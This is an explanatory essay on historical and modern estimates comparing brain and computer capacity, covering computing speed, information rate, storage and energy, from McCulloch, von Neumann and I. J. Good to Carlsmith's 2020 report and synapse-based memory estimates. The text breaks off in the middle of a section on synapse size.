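# Comparing machine computing capacity with human information processing: historical estimates and their assumptions

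## What is being compared, and in what units

Since the 1940s, researchers have tried to put brains and computers on a common numerical scale. Early authors compared nerve cells with relays and vacuum tubes. Later ones estimated how much a person remembers, how fast people take in and act on information, and how much arithmetic a computer would need to do to match a brain. Some wanted to understand the brain, while others, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, wanted to forecast when available hardware would equal it.

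Two recent figures appear to contradict each other. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) put the throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second, which is slower than any telephone modem. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion arithmetic operations a second) is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. No supercomputer reached that speed before 2008.

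Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, sorts each picture into one of 1,000 categories. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely categories yields about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The network performs about 10¹⁰ operations per picture, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. At one picture a second, it outputs about 10 bits per second and performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or a billion operations for every bit. By contrast, a computer copying a disk moves billions of bits while doing almost no arithmetic.

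### Five quantities

A bit is the information gained by settling a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Zheng and Meister illustrate this with the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among 2²⁰, or about a million, so the answers carry 20 bits. A bit is also one binary digit of storage, and eight of these make a byte.

Storage capacity is the number of bits a brain or machine can hold. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives the figures for calculating an upper bound for the brain: about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, times about 5 bits for the strength of each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Bits are easily confused with the number of states a synapse can take. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives each synapse roughly 4.7 distinguishable states, but the work it cites, by Bartol and colleagues,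 reported 4.7 bits. That corresponds to about 26 states, while 4.7 states hold only 2.2 bits.

Information rate is the number of bits per second that a system passes from input to output, excluding variation that doesn't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that for a person, this means how much uncertainty about the outcome of behavior the person removes each second. If a typist strikes the right key harder than usual, the extra force doesn't count. This exclusion matters in comparisons with machines. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares the human rate of 10 bits per second with roughly 8 million for a high-quality YouTube stream, but the 8 million includes every bit sent, even for details no viewer notices, such as the shading of grass. Someone who watches a match only to learn which of two equally good teams won gets one bit from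 the whole broadcast.

The usual unit for operations per second is FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation (an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) on two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Older authors used MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. An instruction may be an addition, a comparison or a fetch from memory, so no fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s. Running compute is the computing needed to operate a finished system, measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total computing used to produce a system by machine learning, measured in FLOP. For ResNet-152 it was about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times the computing needed to classify one picture.

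The remaining two quantities are energy use, in watts, and communication, the rate at which a system moves information among its own parts. Communication is measured in bits (or bytes) per second, like information rate, but it counts internal traffic, most of which never reaches the output.

Carlsmith compares the brain with a single graphics chip, Nvidia's V100 from 2017. Most of the machine figures below come from that comparison. The figure for communication across the brain is a rough estimate that Carlsmith did not check, made by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

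| Quantity | A person | A computer |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in synapses | 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits on a V100 |
| Information rate | about 10 bits/s for a copy typist | about 10 bits/s for ResNet-152 at one picture a second |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as an estimate of what is enough | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a V100 |
| Energy use | about 20 watts for the brain | 300 watts for a V100 |
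| Communication | about 10⁹ bytes/s across the brain | 3 × 10¹¹ bytes/s in and out of a V100 |

The brain stores about 2,000 times as much as the chip and uses a fifteenth of the power, but the chip moves data over its longer connections 300 times as fast. The operations row differs in kind from the others because nobody has measured 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a brain, and Carlsmith does not assume that brains perform anything like a FLOP.

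A machine that leads on one measure can still fail because it falls short on another. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, when running a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) finds that memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips have replaced raw processing as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures assume adequate memory and communication, so they are not enough to identify which actual computer would suffice.

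### The parts of the brain that estimates count

Neurons are signaling cells that receive signals mostly on branching extensions called dendrites and send them along a single fiber, the axon, whose end splits into many terminals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, a neuron fires, sending a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down the axon to the synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Modelers usually summarize the size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight, and much of learning consists of changes in these weights. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most estimates of the brain's computing are calculated from the number of these events.

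The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024) reanalyzed that study in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. With only four brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, by Roberto Lent's group with the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a convincing explanation for the gap. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) nevertheless defends the usual number against criticism of sample size and method, while recommending caution in using such figures. The dispute hardly matters for estimates of computing capacity, because replacing 86 billion with 61 or 99 billion changes a result by less than a third, and the other inputs are far less certain.

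Each neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. The range spans a factor of ten partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Firing rates are even less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith adopts an average of 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, whereas many earlier authors assumed a rate nearer 100. That choice alone can change an estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

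A count of neurons and synapses leaves out other parts of the brain that may matter. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons (textbooks long gave a ratio of ten to one for glia, the main kind), and some of these cells respond to signals. Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and some pass current directly to their neighbors. Knowing the parts is not enough to tell which of them matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce specific behaviors of the worm, but they say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful model needs.

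### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

People often speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. Carlsmith expected the term to have an agreed meaning when he began the project, but ended up with four families of meanings, each with its own problems.

The broadest measure, based on task performance alone, is the fewest FLOP/s with which any system, however built, could do what the brain does. The brain is poor evidence for this minimum because it is only one way of performing the tasks, and nobody knows how close it is to the most efficient way. The minimum is also little help in predicting when machines will match the brain, since engineers may never find a program that achieves it.

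Requiring the machine's methods to be brain-like makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but it is unclear how closely they must match the brain's. A program might keep the division of labor between the two hemispheres but use wholly foreign methods within each, and it is unclear whether that would count as brain-like. The same problem arises for devices that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game *Donkey Kong* the way the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, plays it. One could copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall architecture, and each choice gives a different number. Copying every transistor of a V100 would take far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip delivers, so a definition that requires the lowest level of detail overstates the chip's known capacity.

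Researchers who work on brain emulation make this choice explicitly. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. The definition of emulation lets the modeler choose the level of detail, and more detail requires more FLOP/s.

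Definitions based on findability count only systems that some process could actually produce, such as human engineers with given resources, a particular kind of training, or a search resembling evolution. These definitions are the most useful for forecasting, and Carlsmith favors the one based on the compute needed to run the first human-built systems that perform the tasks. The compute they describe is also the hardest to estimate from biology, because it depends on what future research will discover and what training will yield.

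The last family relies on analogies with other computers, such as asking how many operations per second the brain performs. An operation is whatever the analyst chooses to treat as basic. Ion channels, the pores through which charge enters and leaves a neuron, open and close far more often than impulses reach synapses, so counting channel openings gives a much higher estimate than counting synaptic events. Carlsmith sees more promise in asking for the fewest FLOP/s that would cover any task a perfectly skilled programmer could program the brain to do. This gives the right answer for a V100, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but applying it to a brain requires a rule for what counts as programming. Teaching presumably counts and rebuilding the tissue into a different device presumably doesn't, but many possible interventions fall between the two.

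Some authors use the brain's computing capacity only as a reference unit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* sets one brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within a published range that it gives as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. Like horsepower, the unit is legitimate as long as nobody later treats it as a finding.

### Enough and necessary

Carlsmith explains the aim of the report with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge over a river and has one existing bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is brick, the builders can count the bricks. If it is steel, they must work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. If they succeed, they will know that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough. They will not know the minimum number needed to span the river, because they studied one bridge rather than the limits of bridge-building. The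 number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge is also undefined until someone specifies what the equivalence is for.

One working example proves that an amount of computation is enough for a task, but proving that the amount is necessary requires ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs 999,999 additions, which shows that a million operations are enough. But the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations.

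Even the claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain is less certain because nobody has run a program at that speed that does everything a brain does. Carlsmith gets the number by arguing about how much arithmetic could replace the brain's biological processes, and an error in that step would carry through to the total. Christiano suggested that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods may be close to the most efficient possible and may use most of its resources. If so, a good estimate of how much computation is enough would also be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this suggestion.

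An estimate of how much computing power is enough to match a person is also hard to refute by looking at computers. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, four hundred times Carlsmith's figure, and could not do what a person does. That is compatible with the estimate, which assumes the right software. A machine that matched people at a tenth of Carlsmith's figure would also be compatible with it, since it would show only that less computing power is enough.

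### Questions to put to any estimate

1. Which quantity is it? A figure in bits may be a storage capacity or, per second, a rate. A rate may be the traffic a channel can carry or only the part that matters to a task.

2. Which task? Carlsmith means any cognitive task a human brain can perform, defined by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour. Consciousness is outside the definition. An estimate for recognizing pictures covers much less.

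3. Which parts count? In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulating a brain at several levels of detail. Their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules.

4. What does each event cost? In 1996 Robert Freitas multiplied 10¹⁰ neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁴ bits per second, then divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word and arrived at about 10¹² FLOP/s. Charging one FLOP per synaptic event instead would have given 10¹⁴ from the same biology.

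5. Which conclusion does the author draw? "This much is enough", "nothing less will do" and "the first machines to succeed will use about this much" are separate claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. A date needs further assumptions about the price of hardware, the progress of software and the cost of training.

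## Comparing neurons with relays and vacuum tubes: estimates from the 1940s to the 1960s

The first people to compare brains with computers numerically looked at the number of switches in each and the speed, size and power consumption of a single switch. In the 1940s a machine's switches were electromagnetic relays, in which a magnet opens or closes a contact, and vacuum tubes, in which the voltage on a wire grid blocks a current or lets it through. Either device can represent a binary digit, as can a neuron if all that matters is whether it fires.

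In *The brain computing machine*, the neurophysiologist McCulloch (1949) made this comparison for a meeting of electrical engineers. The comparison rested on a theory of idealized neurons that he and the logician Walter Pitts had published in 1943. In this theory, a neuron fires only when the right combination of inputs fired one time step earlier. A neuron that needs two simultaneous pulses performs the logical operation "and", while one that needs only one of them performs "or". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such neurons can work out any logical consequence of their inputs. The philosopher Piccinini (2004) calls their theory the first modern computational theory of mind and brain. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, believed that the brain resembles a computing machine, while McCulloch said that it is one.

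### McCulloch's ten billion relays

McCulloch described the brain as having about ten billion relays, each with two states (pulse or no pulse). A neuron needs several tenths of a millisecond before it can transmit a second pulse, and it starts its own pulse about half a millisecond after the pulses that excite it arrive. That makes neurons faster than electromagnetic relays, about as fast as thyratrons (gas-filled switching tubes) and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes.

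The brain had more relays than a computer, and they were smaller and used less power. ENIAC, the electronic computer built in Philadelphia for the US Army, had some 10,000 tubes by McCulloch's count, which gave it no more relays than a flatworm. A tube computer with as many relays as a human brain would not fit in a large building, and it would need Niagara Falls for power and the Niagara River for cooling. Neurons were also cheap. If it cost a million dollars to produce a person, each of the brain's ten billion neurons would cost a hundredth of a cent.

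McCulloch did not show the calculation behind his Niagara comparison. A vacuum tube of the period drew 5 to 10 watts, so ten billion would draw 50 to 100 gigawatts. The Niagara River carries about 6,000 cubic meters of water a second down a total drop of about 100 meters, which could yield at most 6 gigawatts. The comparison therefore understates the power the tubes would need by a factor of about ten.

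McCulloch estimated the brain's own power from its blood supply. Each minute a pint of blood flows through the brain and leaves one degree Fahrenheit warmer. A pint of blood weighs about half a kilogram and a Fahrenheit degree is five-ninths of a Celsius degree, so the blood carries off roughly a quarter of a kilocalorie a minute, as McCulloch wrote. That is about 17 watts (0.25 × 4,184 joules ÷ 60 seconds), close to the modern figure of 20. Online transcriptions of the address print McCulloch's result as 2.4 watts, an error that could be the author's, the original printer's or a transcriber's. The comparison with Niagara comes out the same with either figure.

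McCulloch did not multiply the number of parts by their speed, though the address contains the figures needed to do so. Nerve cells can fire 200 times a second but average nearer 20, so ten billion of them produce about 2 × 10¹¹ pulses a second. *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, a lecture McCulloch gave in 1948, put the most that any neuron could sustain at a thousand pulses a second. If tubes are a thousand times faster than that, ENIAC's 10,000 tubes could switch at most 10¹⁰ times a second in total. The brain's total is 20 times larger, even though each of its parts is far slower. Modern estimates change the brain's total less than one might expect, because McCulloch's neuron count was too low and his firing rate too high, and these errors partly offset each other. With 86 billion neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times a second, the total is between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ pulses a second.

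Reliability complicates any such total. McCulloch believed that von Neumann would tolerate one malfunction every four hours in a machine of a few thousand tubes, which requires each tube to err no more than about once in 10¹² operations. The best electromagnetic relays failed about once in 10⁹, and nerve cells did worse. McCulloch thought the brain makes up for this with duplication. The hundred million receptors in each eye feed only about a million cells that signal to the brain, so about a hundred receptors converge on each. If such a cell fired only when all hundred receptors did, and each receptor fired at random half the time, the cell would fire by accident once in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, trials. Real cells can fire when only some of their receptors do, but duplication is still expensive to build into a machine. In the 1948 lecture McCulloch called this the first technically important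 difference between people and robots, since nobody could afford a machine that ran every computation along a hundred parallel paths. So some of the brain's ten billion relays are there to protect against errors, and a machine with better parts might manage with fewer.

McCulloch was pessimistic about hardware. He thought engineers could not compete with nature until they could print a tube's electrodes on plastic, with films one molecule thick between them. Even then they would need switches with many inputs, because as many as a thousand nerve endings can affect whether one large cell fires. But he saw no difference in kind between brains and machines. He said that any machine that could detect a discrepancy between what it calculated and what it put out might "be said to have a will of its own", and he thought machines with enough feedback would develop neuroses. The 1948 lecture opens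 with the prospect of machines replacing brains and leaving thinkers unemployed.

### Von Neumann's comparison of components

The mathematician von Neumann (1958), who had helped shape the design of early electronic computers, measured the gap more carefully in *The Computer & the Brain*. He wrote the book as a set of lectures for Yale while dying of cancer. According to his widow's account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, he took the manuscript into the hospital and never finished it.

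Estimates of how much faster machine components were than neurons differed mostly because they were based on different time intervals. A pulse crosses a synapse and triggers a new pulse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron then needs about 15 thousandths of a second to recover fully. Von Neumann considered the recovery time more significant because it determines how soon a component can be used again. On that basis, tubes and transistors were 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons, whereas McCulloch had said they were a thousand times as fast.

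| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Which leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until ready again | about 10⁻² s | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ s | machine, 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Thickness of the active part | a few times 10⁻⁵ cm | 10⁻² cm (transistor) to 10⁻¹ cm (tube) | neuron, about 10³ |
| Volume per part | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | neuron, 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ W | 0.1 W (transistor), 5 to 10 W (tube) | neuron, 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ |

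The volume and power figures for a neuron come from dividing the brain's volume of one liter and its power of 10 watts by 10¹⁰ cells. In the last row, von Neumann gave the neuron's advantage as a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹, but his inputs give 10⁸ over a transistor and up to 10¹⁰ over a tube.

Von Neumann divided the neuron's advantage in size or power by its disadvantage in speed to compare how many switching actions equal volumes, or equal amounts of power, could perform in the same time. He estimated that nervous tissue was ahead by a factor of about 10⁴. He also concluded that an efficient brain should be highly parallel and an efficient computer mostly serial, because small, slow parts that use little power are better suited to doing very many things at once, while bulky, fast parts are better suited to doing things in sequence.

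He then qualified the factor of 10⁴, because serial and parallel work are not freely interchangeable. A step that needs an earlier result has to wait for it, however many parts are idle. A machine that does a parallel task serially has to store intermediate results, so it needs more memory. A ratio of switching actions doesn't account for the waiting or the extra memory.

Von Neumann departed furthest from McCulloch's picture when he discussed precision. Computers of the 1950s typically carried 10 to 12 decimal digits, although the data in most engineering problems were accurate to only three or four. The computers needed the extra digits because early errors grow over a long calculation. If each step increases an existing error by 5 percent, 425 steps multiply it by a billion.

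Nerves are far from such precision. A receptor signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, usually between 50 and 200 times a second. Von Neumann estimated that machines that represent numbers this way need about a hundred pulses for a precision of one part in a hundred, so a single fiber firing 100 times a second would take a second to deliver two decimal digits. He concluded that the nervous system works with two or three decimal digits. By the same 5 percent rule, a number accurate to one part in a thousand is useless after about 140 steps.

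In exchange, the brain gains reliability. Dropping one pulse from a coded number in a digital machine may turn the result into nonsense, but a nerve's average pulse rate barely changes if one pulse is lost. Von Neumann called the nervous system's notation statistical because the meaning lies in the average, not in the position of each mark. He suggested that correlations between the pulse trains in different fibers might also carry information.

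Low precision implies short chains of calculation. Von Neumann called the number of steps that must follow one another logical or arithmetical depth. His example of a shallow process was the retina, which substantially reorganizes an image in three successive synapses. He inferred that the brain's internal logic and mathematics must differ in structure from the kind people write down. Written mathematics might be a secondary language built on the brain's own, much as one computer can follow instructions that make it imitate another.

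Later machines support only part of this argument. Von Neumann stressed that no known computer could work reliably with only two or three digits. Nvidia's V100, the graphics chip in the previous section's comparison, reaches its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by multiplying 16-bit numbers, which carry about three decimal digits, and neural networks run well on it. The problems people gave to computers in the 1950s needed 12 digits because they involved long chains of arithmetic, but other kinds of computation can work with far fewer.

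Von Neumann also calculated a total for the whole nervous system, 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second, which he used to estimate the capacity of memory. He assumed that a standard receptor accepts about 14 distinct impressions a second, counted each impression as one bit, and treated all 10¹⁰ nerve cells as receptors. This is close to the 2 × 10¹¹ pulses a second implied by McCulloch's figures, and both measure signals passing between parts of the brain. Von Neumann's total therefore does not conflict with Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, which is a rate of output.

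The book draws conclusions about how brains and computers differ in organization but does not forecast thinking machines. Von Neumann warned that even its numerical conclusions were open to revision.

### Good's price for an artificial brain

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, used the same kind of count to estimate the cost of an artificial brain. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) put the number of neurons at 5 × 10⁹ in the cerebral cortex, 10¹⁰ in the whole brain and about 10¹¹ in the whole nervous system, with 20 to 80 dendrites on each cortical neuron. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. A machine costing perhaps $100 million could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems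 of science and technology.

Good treated the number of neurons as an argument against early success. He weighed this against the prospect that electronic units would be more reliable than neurons and, within ten years, perhaps a million times as fast. He also mentioned that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as people. If so, the number of neurons cannot explain why people are so much more capable, and a machine with as many units would not necessarily match human ability.

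Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good offered a date of 1978 and a price, "for what it is worth". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, transcribes the price as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good attributed the high price to the cortex having some 10¹⁰ neurons (twice his earlier number) with perhaps a hundred dendrites each. He added that he might have overestimated, since future components would run a million times as fast as a neuron.

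Good did not say how much that speed would save. At most, one component could replace a million neurons by serving each in turn, so 10¹⁰ neurons would need only 10,000 components. By von Neumann's count, large computers of the 1950s already had between 3,000 and 30,000 components, though much slower ones. But as von Neumann had pointed out, such a machine would also need memory, because it must store each simulated neuron's state and connection strengths while that neuron waits its turn. Storing one bit for each of Good's 10¹² dendrites would take 10¹² bits, and the computers von Neumann described held 10⁵ to 10⁶. Combining a hundred inputs also takes more than one step. Speed could therefore have greatly reduced the number of switches without making the machine affordable.

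In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good priced an artificial neuron at ten dollars, so simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about $100 billion. The 1962 estimate works out at five cents a neuron, 200 times less. He doubted that anyone would pay even £100 million, about $280 million at the time, before seeing the machine work. The potential value was far greater, because an ultraintelligent machine, one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", could design still better machines. He thought a machine of ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, but that doubling the cost could probably make it ultraintelligent.

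In his 1965 paper, Good used the neuron count mainly to choose a design. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, a speed advantage over the brain of about a million to one. He thought this would probably not be enough, since the cortex has five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, all working at once. The first ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel". He imagined artificial neurons that communicated by tiny short-range radios. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of each connection.

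Good also gave a reason to doubt his own argument. Much of the brain's activity could be redundancy that protects against failing neurons, such as McCulloch's hundred parallel paths, so a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer binary operations a second. The number of parts in the brain might then be sufficient for a machine but far more than the minimum. Good kept to the parallel design anyway, partly because leaving most of a machine's components idle at any moment seemed wasteful.

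Good's forecasts about design proved more accurate than his dates. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks running on highly parallel chips, although their neurons are numbers in memory and not physical units with radios. Processors in ordinary computers did not reach a billion cycles a second until 2000. In 1965, Good still thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good offered the 1959 and 1962 dates as guesses and showed no calculation deriving either from the number of neurons.

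### Is a neuron one switch?

All of these comparisons start by treating a neuron as a single switch. McCulloch knew that large cells respond to special combinations of inputs, and Good called the simple threshold rule a slight oversimplification, but neither adjusted his count. Von Neumann explained why an adjustment might be necessary.

A neuron with hundreds of synapses may respond to where pulses arrive as well as how many. Pulses can add up without arriving at exactly the same time, and a cell that has just fired responds differently from a rested one. Some optic nerve fibers signal a change from light to dark, or from dark to light, rather than the steady level of light. Broader electrical potentials might also influence many cells together, making the system partly analog (computing with continuously varying quantities). Von Neumann allowed that these complications might have no useful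 function. If they do have one, he wrote, it probably makes sense to count synapses instead of neurons, which would raise the number of active parts by a factor of 10 to 100.

He did not apply the correction to his other results. If each neuron counts as 10 to 100 switches that work as fast as the neuron, the brain's advantage in switching actions per liter or per watt rises from 10⁴ to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Counting each synapse as a switch, with modern estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, would raise it to 10⁷ or 10⁸, so the choice of what to call a switch can change the result by a factor as large as the original advantage.

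Modern chips show how much depends on that choice. A V100 graphics chip has about 21 billion transistors, roughly twice the number of relays that McCulloch attributed to the brain, and runs at more than a billion cycles a second. A logic gate takes several transistors, but that still leaves billions of gates. On McCulloch's terms, a single chip had roughly matched the brain in number of parts by 2017 and was far faster, yet it could not do everything a person does. This could be because a neuron does the work of many switches, or because the chip lacked the right program or enough memory, and counting parts does not show which.

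The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a more fundamental objection to the assumption in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that all-or-none firing does not make the brain a digital computer, because that depends on how the pulses carry information. In a digital machine, each pulse or its absence is a separate symbol with a definite role. If a nerve's message lies in its rate of firing, or in the way many pulses interact, the brain may be processing continuous quantities even though each pulse is discrete. Dreyfus concluded that the biological evidence did not support the hope of producing intelligence with digital computers and, if anything, counted against it. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's work to be the most substantive criticism of early AI optimism.

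Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second on average. If the exact millisecond of each pulse matters and the pulses come at random, they can carry about 140 bits a second. If only the total in each second matters, and it can be anything from 0 to 200, they carry less than 8. These estimates for the same neuron differ by a factor of nearly 20, and counting cells or pulses cannot settle which is right. Von Neumann's evidence for a statistical notation therefore weakens the case for his decision to count one impression as one bit.

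Dreyfus's argument is less damaging to the possibility of a digital machine that matches the brain. A digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity as closely as needed, and if von Neumann was right that nerves deliver two or three decimal digits of precision, 7 to 10 bits per value are enough. Dreyfus accepted that a digital machine could in principle simulate the physics of an analog brain, but replied that it would then be processing information about the brain's physics and chemistry rather than the information the brain processes. That distinction matters to a theory of how people think, but an estimate of capacity depends on how much arithmetic the simulation would take. If the simulation had to follow the chemistry of each cell, it could need far more than one operation per pulse.

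## Estimating how much a person remembers

The number of switches in a machine is a poor guide to how much it can remember. Von Neumann noted that ENIAC, with 22,000 tubes by his count, held only a few hundred bits in its fastest memory, because it stored them in tubes. By the mid-1950s a machine with half as many switches could hold hundreds of times as much, because engineers had switched to storing bits in magnetic cores and other devices that cost less than tubes. The brain might also store memories in something other than the firing of its cells. Von Neumann thought his contemporaries knew as little about where memory resides as the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm.

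Nobody could measure memory capacity directly, so early authors estimated how much information a person takes in over a lifetime and assumed that the person remembers all of it. Later authors counted the places where the brain could store information, or tested how much people retain. The estimates range from about 10⁹ to nearly 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

### If nothing is forgotten

McCulloch pictured long-term memory as a stack of snapshots in chronological order. Drawing on work by the psychologist John Stroud, he allowed up to ten snapshots a second and guessed that a person has about 10¹⁰ of them by the time of death. At ten a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would collect 2.1 × 10⁸ a year and reach 10¹⁰ in 48 years. Nobody had measured how much one snapshot holds, but McCulloch thought it was probably less than a thousand marks, each either present or absent, for a total of 10¹³ bits,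 or a little over a terabyte. In principle, 33 yes-or-no labels would be enough to find a snapshot again, since 2³³ is nearly 10¹⁰, but he suspected that people use hundreds.

McCulloch thought this total exceeded the number of connections between nerve cells. He concluded that connections might hold the multiplication table or a person's skills, but that the snapshots needed something smaller, about the size of a protein molecule for each mark. That inference no longer holds, because current counts of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would be enough to store 10 to 100 such stacks at one bit per synapse.

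McCulloch reports that the physicist Heinz von Foerster had reached a molecular account of memory by another route, combining theoretical physics with data on how people learn nonsense syllables. He inferred that memory consists of some 10²¹ altered protein molecules, which the brain maintains with about a hundredth of a watt. In this account, each trace must copy itself into a new molecule to survive. His energy per step is that of an infrared photon, about 7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a hundredth of a watt supports 1.4 × 10¹⁷ steps a second, or one step per molecule roughly every two hours. Von Foerster believed, reasonably before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, that only proteins could produce copies of themselves. The problem of how short-lived molecules hold lasting memories remains. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* notes that most proteins turn over within months,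 and that most current models rely on Francis Crick's idea of a molecular switch that passes its state on to its replacements.

Von Neumann's sum was simpler. He took his figure for the whole nervous system, 14 bits a second for each of 10¹⁰ cells, and ran it for a 60-year life, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

Von Neumann's estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits equals 35 billion gigabytes. Alan Turing had earlier put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, a range that *Artificial Stupidity* describes as still generally accepted. Von Neumann's figure is 280,000 times the top of that range. It assumes "no true forgetting", meaning that impressions may leave the center of attention but never disappear. He wrote that there was some evidence for this but cited none. By his figures, the brain had a million times as many switches as a computer and at least 10¹⁴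 times the memory, yet he thought the second ratio was not unreasonably larger than the first. Storing his total in 10¹⁴ synapses would require nearly 3 million bits in each.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 28 million, almost all of it due to the rate of intake. McCulloch put the rate at 10,000 bits a second, counting the content of finished perceptions. Von Neumann put it at 1.4 × 10¹¹ because he included even cells that only relay signals from other cells. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes von Neumann's result as a count of all the nerve impulses in a lifetime and considers it almost certainly too high. Even McCulloch's rate is hard to reconcile with how little people can report. Zheng and Meister suggest asking guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them, which shows that they never took in most of the detail.

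### Counting the places to store it

Most neuroscientists now think that memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, which gives researchers something physical to count. The upper bound of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits assumes about 5 bits per synapse. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) derived this figure by using the variation in synapse size to work out how many different strengths a synapse can have.

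Many synapses that excite a neuron sit on spines, small knobs on its dendrites, and stronger synapses have spines with bigger heads. Bartol and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus (a region involved in forming new memories) about six thousandths of a millimeter across. The block contained 287 complete spines, and across their data the largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

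The number of distinct sizes that fit into that range depends on how precisely the brain sets each one. In some places in the tissue, one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite, so both had the same history of incoming and outgoing signals. If that history sets their strength, they should be the same size, and any difference between them measures the imprecision. In 17 such pairs from three animals, the standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3 percent of the mean. When an axon's two synapses were on different dendrites, they were no more alike than synapses picked at random.

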